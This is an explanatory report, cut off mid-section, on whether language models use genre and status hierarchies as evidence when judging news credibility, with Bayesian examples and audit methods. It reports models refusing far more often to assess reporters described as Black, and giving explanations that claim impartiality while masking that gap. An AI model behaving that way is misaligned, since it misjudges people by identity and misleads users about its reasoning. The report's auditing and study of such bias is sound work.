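# Do language models treat social and genre hierarchies as standards of evidence when they judge credibility?

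## How language models judge credibility, and which hierarchies are at issue

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue whatever text they receive. People now use them to judge whether a news story is real, which websites deserve trust and which research papers deserve attention. Critics argue that these judgments reproduce rankings people already hold, such as political reporting above celebrity news or a famous university above an obscure one, and present them as assessments of evidence. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) compared how four models treated real celebrity stories and real public-affairs stories, and argued that such systems "operationalize and reproduce existing genre hierarchies as epistemic criteria". A genre hierarchy is a shared ranking of kinds of writing by seriousness, and an epistemic criterion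 is a standard that counts for or against believing something. Lai's claim is that a model treats "this is gossip" as a reason to answer "this is false".

Platforms and fact-checkers can use a model to flag likely misinformation, and a wrong flag may push a true story out of people's feeds. AI search tools choose web pages and condense them into one answer, so a reader may never learn of a source the tool skipped. In peer review, a model can score a manuscript or draft the comments an editor reads.

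### From a text to a verdict

A language model generates a credibility verdict the same way it generates any other text. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

Using a simple prompt, Lai asked the model to read a news article, decide whether it was real or fake, and reply with a label, a credibility score from 0 to 1, and a one-sentence rationale. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no worked examples, and the model had no search tool.

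The model writes the number in such a reply as text, just as it writes the label. A score of 0.8 would mean an 80 percent chance only if someone had checked that about eight in ten articles with that score are real. The rationale comes last, so unless the model has worked through the question beforehand, as many recent models can, it gives the label before writing out any reasoning. The rationale may justify the label without describing what produced it.

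Researchers who can see a model's probabilities do not have to rely on the written answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models two conflicting pieces of information with the answer options A and B, and read off the probability of each letter as the next token. They then rescaled the two figures so that they add up to one:

$$P(A) = \frac{P'(A)}{P'(A) + P'(B)}$$

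Here $P'$ is the raw probability. If A has 0.45 and B has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the rescaled probability of A is 0.75. This figure can capture effects that a label misses. For example, adding a source's name might lower it from 0.75 to 0.60 without changing the model's choice.

Any part of the input that changes these probabilities can change the verdict, whether an impossible date or a sensational adjective. The basic procedure has no separate step to distinguish evidence from tone.

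The operator's choice of input therefore matters a good deal. For example, a model that receives only an article reporting that an actor has filed for divorce can respond to the article's wording, its internal consistency and its fit with patterns from training. It cannot look up the court filing. Lai's experiment used this text-only setup.

Judging the source means rating a story's publisher, which a system can do without looking at the story. Some systems use ratings made by people. Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news sites from 0 to 100, and *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used those scores to study which sites search-enabled models cite. Each score covers a whole site, so the divorce story gets the same score as the outlet's election coverage. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of models that people use to look for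 information, used the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check but cautioned that the service covers only Western sources.

Checking the claim means looking for evidence beyond the article and its publisher. *WildSEEK* did this with Loki, an open-source program that breaks a text into individual claims, decides which are worth checking, writes search queries, retrieves evidence for and against them, and verifies each one. Loki gets the evidence from Google's search engine and uses a language model for every other step.

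Working systems combine these tasks. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025) describes a system that retrieves web pages to test a story, then scores each page on its similarity in wording and meaning, its date and the credibility of its domain. The domain gets one of four values, for high, medium, low or unknown credibility. Even a page from an unrated site gets a credibility value, which helps determine how much the page counts as evidence. A source's standing can therefore affect the verdict even when the system checks the story against retrieved pages.

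### Credibility, reliability and false alarms

That framework calls its combined figure a "reliability score", and NewsGuard uses the same word for its ratings. The word covers two things, which this report calls credibility and reliability. Credibility is how far a human or machine judge believes a source or text. For a machine, "believes" refers to the label or score it outputs. Reliability is how often a source or kind of text is right, which could in principle be counted.

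Lai recounts that in 2009 the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. The report was true throughout that hour, regardless of what people thought of TMZ. But one true report is weak evidence of TMZ's reliability, which depends on how many of its other reports proved true.

A credibility system is software that scores, labels, ranks or filters content by how believable it rates that content. It can label a fake story real or a real story fake. Researchers call the second error a false positive, because "positive" means that the system has labeled something fake. The false-positive rate is the share of real items that the system labels fake.

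If a system labels two of ten real articles fake, its false-positive rate is 20 percent. If it then receives five fake articles and labels them all fake, its overall accuracy rises from 80 to about 87 percent, but its false-positive rate remains 20 percent because that rate is calculated only from real articles.

The errors may also be unevenly distributed. If five of the ten real articles are about celebrities and five about politics, and both errors are on celebrity stories, the error rate is 40 percent for celebrity stories and zero for political ones. Lai's main measure is this kind of difference, between the error rates for real entertainment stories and real hard news. Ten articles would be far too few to establish such a difference, because two errors distributed at random would fall in the same group 44 percent of the time.

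### Hard news and soft news

The genre ranking in dispute grew out of newsroom shorthand. *Hard and soft news* (Reinemann, Stanyer and colleagues, 2012) reports that American journalists were apparently the first to sort stories into "hard" and "soft". Scholars adopted the terms from them.

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman spent a little over two years observing a local television station and a daily newspaper for *Making News by Doing Work* (1973). She asked the staff what they meant by "hard news" and "soft news", and they struggled to define the terms and gave examples instead. Hard news included the governor's message to the legislature, a murder and a bank hold-up, while soft news included a bus driver who wishes every passenger good morning and a feature about a lonely female bear. They summarized the difference by saying that hard news concerns important matters and soft news concerns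 interesting ones.

The summary did not work well in practice. The station ran some events as features that its main competitor ran as hard news, and vice versa. Tuchman concluded that the terms made more sense as a way of organising work, since a hard story is urgent and a soft one can wait.

Almost nothing in these accounts concerns accuracy. The exception is that her informants also described hard news as "factual presentations" of newsworthy events. That makes soft news sound less than factual, though the soft news story about the bus driver who said good morning was presumably true as well.

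Nearly forty years later, scholars still had no agreed definition of hard and soft news. Reinemann and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found that 20 used a story's topic to tell hard from soft and 13 used its style. Fewer used how journalists produced the story, what it emphasised or how audiences received it. Some researchers counted disasters as hard news and others as soft. The reviewers proposed a scale instead of two categories. On their definition, a story is harder the more it bears on political decisions, the more it places events in a wider context and stresses consequences for society over those for individuals, and the more impersonal and unemotional its style. Topic counts most, so an emotional report on a politically relevant event is still harder than a dry report on an irrelevant one. The definition does not include truth, so a false report of a cabinet vote could rank as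 harder news than a true report of a wedding.

The distinction between hard and soft news becomes a ranking when people value one more than the other. Reinemann and colleagues observe that the terms very often come with judgements about the quality of journalism and assumptions about what the media should do in a democracy. Lai draws on journalism scholarship in which hard news is the profession's prestige form, while soft and entertainment news are considered lighter, more subjective and less consequential.

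*The Gender of “soft” and “hard” news* (North, 2016) analysed a survey of women journalists in Australia, who recognised this ranking from their own workplaces. They understood soft news as less important within their organisations than politics and sport, the areas that men most often covered. Studies of news content usually class sport as soft, so its high standing in these newsrooms suggests that prestige depends partly on who does the work.

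In *The struggle for authority and legitimacy*, Banjac and Hanusch (2023) interviewed 26 political and 22 lifestyle journalists and editors in South Africa about what the researchers call an "artificial hierarchy" between the two fields. The interviewees reinforced the hierarchy in some ways, such as citing the greater dangers that political reporters face, and challenged it in others, such as treating lifestyle journalism as economically beneficial.

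Lower prestige does not always lead to lower belief. When it does, it is because the source is seen as less legitimate. In *Metajournalistic Discourse and the Meanings of Journalism*, Carlson (2015) describes how people inside and outside the profession compete to set the boundaries of acceptable journalistic practice. In his book *Journalistic Authority*, he counts the textual forms of news, along with professional identity, among the foundations of journalists' authority. Lai takes from Carlson a distinction between truth, which is whether an account corresponds to reality, and validity, which is whether people recognise a way of knowing things as legitimate. A gossip column, for example, can be true but lack validity. Lai interprets some models' answers to questions about truth as partly reflecting validity.

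### Institutions, credentials and ways of speaking

A genre hierarchy ranks kinds of writing, while a status hierarchy ranks people or institutions by respect and presumed competence. Sociologists linked status to who is believed long before language models existed. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *hierarchy of credibility*, Howard S. Becker introduced that phrase in 1967. He argued that people see those at the top of an organisation or a society as more credible than those at the bottom, who often have no voice at all.

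Expectation states theory, a sociological account of how groups form rankings, also suggests why those rankings last. According to the theory as described in *Rational and irrational bases of commitment to group hierarchies* (2001), group members believe that higher-status members are more competent, and they act on that belief. For example, if a committee lets a professor speak longest because of the professor's status, the professor will appear to have contributed most, which reinforces the belief.

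A status marker is a visible sign of rank. In a model's input, it is a piece of text, such as an agency's name above a table of facts, "Dr" before a surname, or a university's name under the title of a paper. Schuster and colleagues built their experiments around such markers. They compared government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users as sources. Within those groups, they varied a newspaper's circulation, a person's academic title, gender and age, and a social media user's follower count and whether the username looked like a real name.

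They also borrowed the distinction between presumed and reputed credibility from earlier research. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as that a civil registry gets birth dates right. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about a source, and the researchers used circulation and follower counts as proxies for it. A model could respond to either kind without any record of how often the source had been correct.

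Ways of speaking belong on the same list. Readers can place a writer socially within a sentence or two from dialect, grammar and degree of formality, often without noticing that they are doing it. These markers are harder to remove than a name. Deleting the byline hides the writer's university and title, but the dialect remains because it is part of the wording. Genre is hard to remove for the same reason, and a celebrity story still reads like one without its outlet's name.

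## When a mark of status becomes a standard of evidence

A status marker can act as a proxy, a criterion or a prejudice in a judgment of credibility. Suppose a reader gives a story extra weight because it appeared in a well-known newspaper. The newspaper's name is a proxy if the reader relies on it only because its stories usually turn out to be true, and would set it aside for better evidence. It is a criterion if the reader treats the newspaper's standing itself as a reason to believe the story, regardless of whether it predicts accuracy. It is a prejudice if the reader also keeps ranking outlets by status despite contrary evidence, for instance by still doubting a less prestigious outlet after a long run of correct reports.

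In *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that hearers need social stereotypes as rules of thumb when they judge on the spot whether to believe someone. Whether this use is proper or misleading depends on the stereotype. On her account, a stereotype becomes a prejudice when the person who holds it resists counter-evidence. Even an accurate stereotype can be a prejudice if the person would have kept it had the facts been different.

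A single verdict rarely shows whether a model is using a marker of status as a fair rule of thumb or as a fixed rule, since either could lead it to label a gossip item fake. The difference appears when the evidence changes but the marker stays the same, because a model applying a fixed rule would still give the same verdict.

### How much a source's word is worth

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a source's word deserves. Let $q$ be the source's reliability, here the probability that it reports a claim correctly, and assume that $q$ is the same for true and false claims. When the source reports that a claim is true, the odds on the claim should change as follows:

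$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an actor has filed for divorce, or odds of 1 to 4. A site that is right 80 percent of the time then reports the filing. The reader should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the chance to 50 percent. For a newspaper that is right 95 percent of the time, the multiplier is 19 and the chance rises to about 83 percent. The chance should stay at 20 percent if the site is right only half the time, because the multiplier is then 1.

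Sources also pass on evidence that is itself uncertain, as when a careful newspaper accurately quotes a confused witness. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, worked out this case with two urns. One urn holds a share $p$ of red chips and the other the same share of blue chips. A reporter draws a chip from one of them and announces its color. A report of red should multiply the odds on the red urn by

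$$\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)}$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.8, the multiplier is 0.68/0.32, and a judge who began at 50 percent should move to 68 percent. Seeing the red chip directly would have justified moving to 80 percent. If the reporter's reliability is one half, the report adds no information, however different the urns are. For any more reliable reporter, reliability caps the multiplier at $q/(1-q)$.

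A good proxy should lose influence as direct evidence comes in. Suppose the reader of the divorce story now finds the court filing, and such a document is 1,000 times more likely to turn up if the actor has filed than if not. The reader's confidence that the actor has filed rises from 50 percent to 99.90 percent if they started with the 80 percent site, and from 83 percent to 99.98 percent if they started with the newspaper. The difference due to the choice of source shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than a tenth of a point.

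In that example, each source keeps its multiplier and the filing outweighs it. Evidence about the source should also change the multiplier. Suppose a reader expects a prestigious outlet to be right 80 percent of the time and an unknown one 50 percent, and holds each expectation as firmly as if it rested on ten checked reports. If both outlets then get 18 of their next 20 reports right, the reader's estimates should rise to 87 and 77 percent, which cuts the gap from 30 points to 10. Once each outlet has got 180 of 200 reports right, the gap should be under two points. A reader who still kept the two outlets 30 points apart would be treating the name as a criterion.

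Language models give more credence to informants with better track records, within limits. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, described a fictional village where two informants forecast the river level each week. One was right in 18 weeks of 20 and the other in 10. On new river forecasts, all six models rated the better forecaster's claims higher, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five of the six also favored that informant's natural explanations of other village events, such as goat pens causing a fever, but hardly favored the informant's explanations involving spirits. The models had initially rated the spirit claims close to zero, which could account for part of the difference. But when Guan told them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the difference remained in four of those five.

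The models also trusted the better forecaster's natural explanations less when the forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts, even though the record of hits and misses was the same. Their caution may be sensible, because a person's method affects whether their success will carry over to new questions. But the models would have given the same ratings if they were just penalizing talk of spirits, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which reason is correct.

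### The argument in five premises

Lai's charge that models turn genre hierarchies into epistemic criteria bundles together several claims that need different evidence. For status markers in general, the argument has five premises:

1. Verdicts change with status markers when the content stays the same.
2. The changes follow a stable order.
3. Models inherited that order from people.
4. The order carries more weight than the markers' information about reliability can justify.
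5. The system presents the result as an assessment of evidence.

To check whether content explains a model's verdicts, researchers can use a label-swap test, which keeps a text fixed and changes only the name or other marker attached to it. When Schuster and colleagues attached different sources to conflicting answers, 11 of their 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. If the labels had made no difference, any pattern in the verdicts would have come from what the texts said, and the argument would have failed. Genre is harder to test because nobody can turn a celebrity story into a political one without changing what it reports. Comparing different articles, as Lai does, therefore cannot establish the first premise by itself.

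Schuster and colleagues found that every model ranked the four source types consistently, so a model that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred agencies to individuals. The rankings were similar across models, with an agreement score of 0.74 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The models therefore favored some types of source over others. If the labels had changed verdicts in no constant direction, that would still be a good reason not to use a system, but it would not favor any group.

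Which speaker a model finds more credible can also depend on the subject. In another of Guan's experiments, models rated the credibility of meaningless New Age statements that the prompt attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan ran each of the six models in two formats, and the spiritual leader scored higher in ten of the twelve combinations. The other two were practically level. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the physicist scored higher in ten of the twelve. The models seem to have favored whichever speaker suited the vocabulary, rather than applying one ranking of prestige to everything.

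The same experiment complicates the claim that the models inherited their judgments from people. In an earlier study, people who judged the original New Age statements gave the scientist 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader 3.69, so the models reversed the human ranking. The models may still have learned from human writing that this is how spiritual leaders talk, but they did not copy these participants' judgments of the speakers.

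A model can also learn to defer to a source without any human ranking of sources. For *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. A bias that arose this way could do as much damage as one learned from a social hierarchy, but it would be a defect of training rather than a reproduction of that hierarchy.

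The fourth premise distinguishes a fault in the model from a fault in the world. A model that gives a marker only the weight its record supports is using a proxy properly, even when the result hurts an obscure outlet. Guo and colleagues tested how two small models weigh a source's record. They gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions and said that a predictor with a stated accuracy $r$ had picked a particular answer. A Bayesian who accepted the description would change the log-odds of that answer by $\log(3r/(1-r))$, which is zero at 25 percent, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below it. Both models moved toward the predictor's answer even when the stated accuracy was zero. They also made too little of the difference between bad sources and good ones. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have added 5.89 to the shift in log-odds, but it added 1.46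 in one model and 0.40 in the other. The models had only two to four billion parameters, so these figures may not carry over to the systems most people use.

Larger models do not simply defer too much to status either. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, told them what a named news site had supposedly answered, and recorded how much their answers changed. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Popularity is closer to status, so the slightly higher correlation with popularity fits the critics' view, but both correlations are tiny. The models also had some information about reliability that they did not use. When a prompt asked them to rate each source first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the researchers' reliability scores.

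Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar split between recognizing a good source and relying on it. They gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' track records. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source at least 99 percent of the time, but the swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and left Qwen's unchanged. When the researchers added trusted verification that settled the question, both models chose correctly every time, as a judge using sources only as proxies would. The fourth premise therefore needs to be tested separately for each model and marker, and the test requires knowing how often each source is right as well as swapping the labels.

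The fifth premise concerns what users see. In the urn game, models often declined to assess a reporter whose race the prompt mentioned, which amounts to setting $q$ at one half and ignoring the report. One explanation read, "the participant's race and age are not used in the assessment." A user would take that for impartiality. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that the perceived objectivity of AI output can lend credence to social biases, so that people trust the output over the experience of those it misjudges. A system that displayed "low rating from NewsGuard" beside a story would make the fifth premise false. Its ranking might still be unfair, but readers would know what it was based on and could discount it.

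### Testimonial injustice

Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her opening example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father silences her by contrasting female intuition with facts. He misses a truth he badly needs, and he wrongs Marge as someone who knows things. Prejudice can also produce a credibility excess, in which a hearer believes a speaker more than they otherwise would. An accent can lower or raise a speaker's credibility in these ways. It seldom makes a hearer reject something obvious, but it can affect how far they believe a stranger.

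*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies Fricker's account to what AI systems report about themselves. It places the fault in hearers discounting a statement because of the speaker's category, rather than because the statement is incoherent or implausible. Lai alleges something similar about gossip.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, turn the idea into a quantity that an auditor could track:

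$$\Delta = |r_s - c_{h \leftarrow s}|$$

Here $r_s$ is the reliability of speaker $s$, and $c_{h \leftarrow s}$ is the credibility that hearer $h$ gives that speaker. A reporter who is right 90 percent of the time and whom a system credits at 60 percent has a deficit of 0.3. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a reporter who is right 60 percent of the time and credited at 90 percent also scores 0.3. Quaresmini and colleagues intend the formula to measure shortfalls, so an auditor who uses it should keep the sign to distinguish them from excesses. They add that because attention on a platform is scarce, unearned credibility for one user can directly reduce the credibility another receives.

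They do not offer the formula as a full account of the wrong, since a gap counts as injustice only when it is systematic and structured by identity-based prejudice. The baseline also matters. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) starts from the norm that credibility should match the evidence, but evidence can mislead. A hearer who happens to have come across only a good reporter's rare mistakes will underrate that reporter, and the formula will register a deficit even though the hearer has done nothing wrong. Much the same could happen to a model that receives an article without information about its author's record.

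Arnold and colleagues found a credibility deficit that an ordinary audit would miss. They kept the report the same and varied only the description of the person making it. At the widest gap, in one model configuration, the model declined to assess a Black-described reporter in 46 percent of sessions and a white-described one in 9 percent. When the models did assess the reporters, they trusted the Black-described ones slightly more. Suppose a model trusts both reporters at 0.7 whenever it assesses them. An auditor who drops the refusals would see no difference. But if each refusal counts as 0.5, average trust at the refusal rates above is about 0.61 for the Black-described reporter and 0.68 for the white-described one.

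This gap did not behave like a prejudice in Fricker's sense. The researchers also ran the game over twelve rounds, scoring the models' trust and telling them after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and reporters described as white with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. The models had been discarding reports by default and stopped when they had a record to go on, but many deployed systems never get that feedback.

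Testimonial injustice is done to people as knowers, so a genre cannot suffer it, but its writers and readers can still be harmed. When a model labels a true celebrity story fake, the writer gets less credibility than the story deserves, and readers may miss something true. Whether this counts as injustice in Fricker's sense depends on the reason for the error. Her central cases involve prejudice about identities such as gender, race and class, which affects a person at work, in politics and in private life. Distrust of gossip is narrower, since a reporter can escape it by moving to the politics desk.

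The problem is more serious if genre is a proxy for gender, as North's survey of women journalists suggests it sometimes is. A model that had learned that association could penalize women's work even without a byline. Lai's experiment compared genres and did not test this. Labeling a true story fake is an error whoever wrote it, so the complaint about accuracy does not depend on whether models also penalize women.

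### The case for judging by the source

Nobody can check everything. Lipton (1998) observes in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that even scientists doing their own experiments rely on other people's word, beginning with the labels on the chemicals. Readers can check even less. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) draws on research showing that people judge the source when they lack the competence to judge the content. A patient reading about a drug interaction, for example, usually has to rely on the source.

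Institutions can also earn the trust they receive. A newspaper that employs editors, prints corrections and can lose a libel suit faces consequences for its mistakes, while an anonymous account can vanish and come back under another name. Wording is a weaker guide to credibility because anyone can imitate it. Lai cites research in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets reduced the performance of leading detectors by up to 38 percent. A long record of accuracy is much harder to fake, so a system that ignored sources to be fair to obscure ones would be easier to fool.

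Professional practice supports this view. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names misled them. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving the site after a quick look and opening new tabs to find out who was behind it. They reached better-supported conclusions in less time. Ordinary users seem to want something similar from AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, and most agreed that a model should revise its answer more for a more reliable source. On this view, the problem with current models is that they use sources too little and too clumsily.

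These points defeat a blanket objection to status markers, but they do not justify every use of one. The fact-checkers looked at the source first, but they did so by gathering evidence about it, and the people who trusted the visible marks of authority did worse. A text-only model cannot look up other sources. It has only the marker and the associations it learned in training, which puts it closer to the students than to the fact-checkers. The defense therefore applies much better to a system that can search or draw on maintained records of accuracy than to the setup Lai tested.

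### Gentlemen, TMZ and the National Enquirer

The historian Steven Shapin studied whose word members of the Royal Society accepted in 17th-century England. According to Lipton, Shapin concluded that they broadly accepted the word of gentlemen. Gentlemen were a small class, numbering about 16,000 in a population of four million in 1600, according to an online summary of Shapin's book, *A Social History of Truth*. Contemporaries reasoned that a free man had no motive to lie and that a virtuous one was committed to the truth. Under the honor code, a gentleman also faced severe consequences for rejecting another's word.

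The argument from motive treats rank as a proxy. A man who depends on nobody has less reason to slant his report, and in principle someone could have tested this by comparing gentlemen's claims with the facts. But the argument supports at most their honesty. Lipton complains that Shapin puts too little emphasis on competence, and a man with an independent income may still not know how to read a barometer. The honor code instead pushed toward prejudice, because evidence against a gentleman's word is of little use if nobody dares to bring it up.

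Lipton notes that the scientists looked beyond rank and, like everyone else, considered how many witnesses there were, how skilled they were and whether their accounts agreed. The London Review of Books' review of *A Social History of Truth* quotes Robert Boyle, a leading figure in the Society, calling it "improper" to rely on testimony where reason or an easy experiment could settle the matter. Rank could thus be a reasonable proxy for credibility when no experiment was available, but it could also block inquiry when manners forbade a challenge.

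TMZ's report of Michael Jackson's death is a simpler case, because better evidence arrived within the hour. A careful reader could reasonably have withheld judgment until the networks confirmed the story. A prompt that accepts only "real" or "fake" doesn't allow that answer, so justified caution can be counted as a false positive. After the confirmation, TMZ's standing should have counted for almost nothing, like the divorce site's after the court filing. Anyone who still doubted the story because a gossip site had broken it would have been using genre as a criterion.

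The National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid, reported that John Edwards, a former senator who had sought the 2008 Democratic presidential nomination, was having an extramarital affair. The story was true, but Lai recounts that the mainstream press at first declined to pursue it. An editor could defend that decision because newsrooms have limited staff and tabloid tips may, on average, not be worth pursuing. The Edwards and Jackson stories do not refute this defense. People remember them because they were right, and two correct stories are little evidence of how often either outlet is wrong. But even a tip with a one-in-five chance of being true can be worth checking when it concerns a possible president.

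In the Edwards case, the marker affected whether anyone looked for evidence, and Bayes' rule cannot account for evidence that nobody collects. If other newsrooms ignore everything a tabloid prints, its true stories go unconfirmed and its reputation cannot improve, even if no editor ever rejects a proven fact. An AI search tool that omits low-rated sites from its results does the same thing automatically, and its users cannot know which stories it left out.

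## How to tell an inherited hierarchy from noise and from real differences in reliability

Suppose an auditor tests a credibility system on true stories, and the system labels a larger share of the entertainment stories fake than of the political ones. Lai found such gaps, of about nine and ten percentage points, in two of four models. The system may have inherited a ranking of genres from people. The gap could also be noise, a flaw in the dataset, or a sensible response to real differences between the genres in how often their stories are true or how easily anyone can check them.

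If the gap is noise, it should change size or direction when the auditor repeats the test and shrink toward zero as the auditor adds stories and runs.

If a system rates entertainment stories as less credible because they really are less reliable, its ratings should depend on each outlet's record. It should then rate a gossip site with a long history of accuracy about as highly as a newspaper. A separate possibility is that the system gives lower ratings to stories that are hard to check, even though such stories can be true. A report that an actor's marriage is unhappy may rest on one unnamed friend, while a cabinet vote is recorded in minutes. If this difference explains the ratings, the system should also give low ratings to political stories with unnamed sources and high ratings to stories based on a celebrity's court filing. The gap between its ratings of entertainment and political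 stories should narrow once it can search for evidence.

Some stories labeled real in the dataset may be false, some texts may be cut off, and the political stories may be unusually easy to recognize as true. A gap caused by these flaws should disappear when someone rechecks the labels or uses another dataset.

An inherited hierarchy should survive all these checks. The model's verdicts should follow the human ranking even when only the social or genre marker changes, and the gap between verdicts should be larger than differences in reliability can justify. Several explanations can be true at once, so the auditor has to estimate how much of the gap each one accounts for.

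### Why repetition does not remove a bias

A simple model shows what repeated runs can settle. Let $y_{ir}$ be the credibility score that a system gives item $i$ on run $r$:

$$y_{ir} = a_i + b\,m_i + e_{ir}$$

The item effect $a_i$ is the score the text would get without the marker. The variable $m_i$ is 1 if the item carries the marker and 0 if it does not, and $b$ is the marker effect. The run error $e_{ir}$ averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean score over $R$ independent runs is

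$$\bar{y}_i = a_i + b\,m_i + \bar{e}_i, \qquad \text{SD}(\bar{e}_i) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Only the error term depends on $R$. Suppose a gossip label lowers a story's credibility score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the run error has a standard deviation of 0.20. If an auditor scores the story once with the label and once without it, the expected difference is 0.10 but its standard error is 0.28, so one comparison is nearly useless. With 100 runs of each version, the expected difference is still 0.10 but the standard error falls to 0.028, which makes the bias easier to detect.

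Repetition does not remove item effects either. When the auditor compares different stories, the expected gap between entertainment ($E$) and hard news ($H$) is

$$(\bar{a}_E - \bar{a}_H) + b$$

and the whole of it could come from the texts. In a label-swap test, $a_i$ is the same for both versions, so it cancels and $b$ remains.

A real system's rating can depend on the item, the prompt, the model, the run and the interactions among them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) separates these effects and illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 written requests, using four prompts, three models and five runs. Repeated runs of one prompt and model agreed closely, at .91 to .94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability of a single rating was only .74 when variation across other suitable prompts and models was also counted. Five runs raised it to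 .78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to .88.

Kishore also biased the simulated models to score longer answers higher than the human raters did. The models' ratings still passed every check of reliability and of agreement with the human raters. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with answer length. A bias against gossip could pass the same checks, so an auditor has to test for it specifically.

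### How much verdicts change from run to run

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, which operators control with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same verdict.

A model set to temperature zero often does not give the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. Two runs on the same item gave different verdicts 0.13 percent of the time for the steadiest model and 9.7 percent for the least steady. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5 percent overall, but about 40 percent on the items where its verdict ever changed. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. Earlier work suggests that small rounding differences arise when a server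 processes many requests together, and that some models send a request through different internal parts depending on the other requests being processed with it.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 trials on each of 29 questions with two older OpenAI models. At the models' default temperature, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. At temperature zero, the figures were 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes may reflect order rather than chance. Ayyagari instead measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If nine runs out of ten agree, that measure gives 20 percent (9 of 45 pairs), while Yagubyan's gives 10 percent.

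Newer models still vary between runs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. None of these studies had models judge whether news was real, but the problem occurs in that task too. When Lai reran false alarms with one model, 37.8 percent of them changed label.

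Unstable verdicts can still produce a stable gap. In Ayyagari's main test, the same models were in the top group on every run, even though individual verdicts changed, because most of the changes canceled out. Ayyagari traced most of the remaining uncertainty about closely ranked models to the limited number of questions. An auditor trying to confirm a gap may therefore learn more from adding new stories than from rerunning the old ones.

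Run error can still widen a gap between genres, because the genre whose scores are closer to the cutoff will have more real stories pushed past it and labeled false. Even if run error doesn't bias the scores, the labels may show more false alarms for entertainment.

### Changing one thing at a time

Reordering the options shows whether a model favors a particular position. If a prompt always lists the newspaper first, a model that favors whatever comes first will seem to favor newspapers. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options in multiple-choice questions across 24 models and found a preference that stayed with the answer letter when the content moved, but the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. For a model that judges news, the equivalent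 test is to ask whether an article is "fake or real" as well as "real or fake".

The auditor should also reword the prompt. Yagubyan found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The new wording must keep the task the same. Kishore warns that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different test. For example, asking whether a reader could verify an article differs from asking whether it is real, and a gap between genres may be reasonable on the first question. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge gives consistent results across prompts before comparing it with people.

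Label swaps come next, and Schuster and colleagues show how to run one carefully. Each model saw two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or organization, so it could not know the answer from training. They recorded the probability of each answer with no sources attached, then attached an invented source to each table and asked again. The source effect is the change:

$$P(A \mid \text{sources}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

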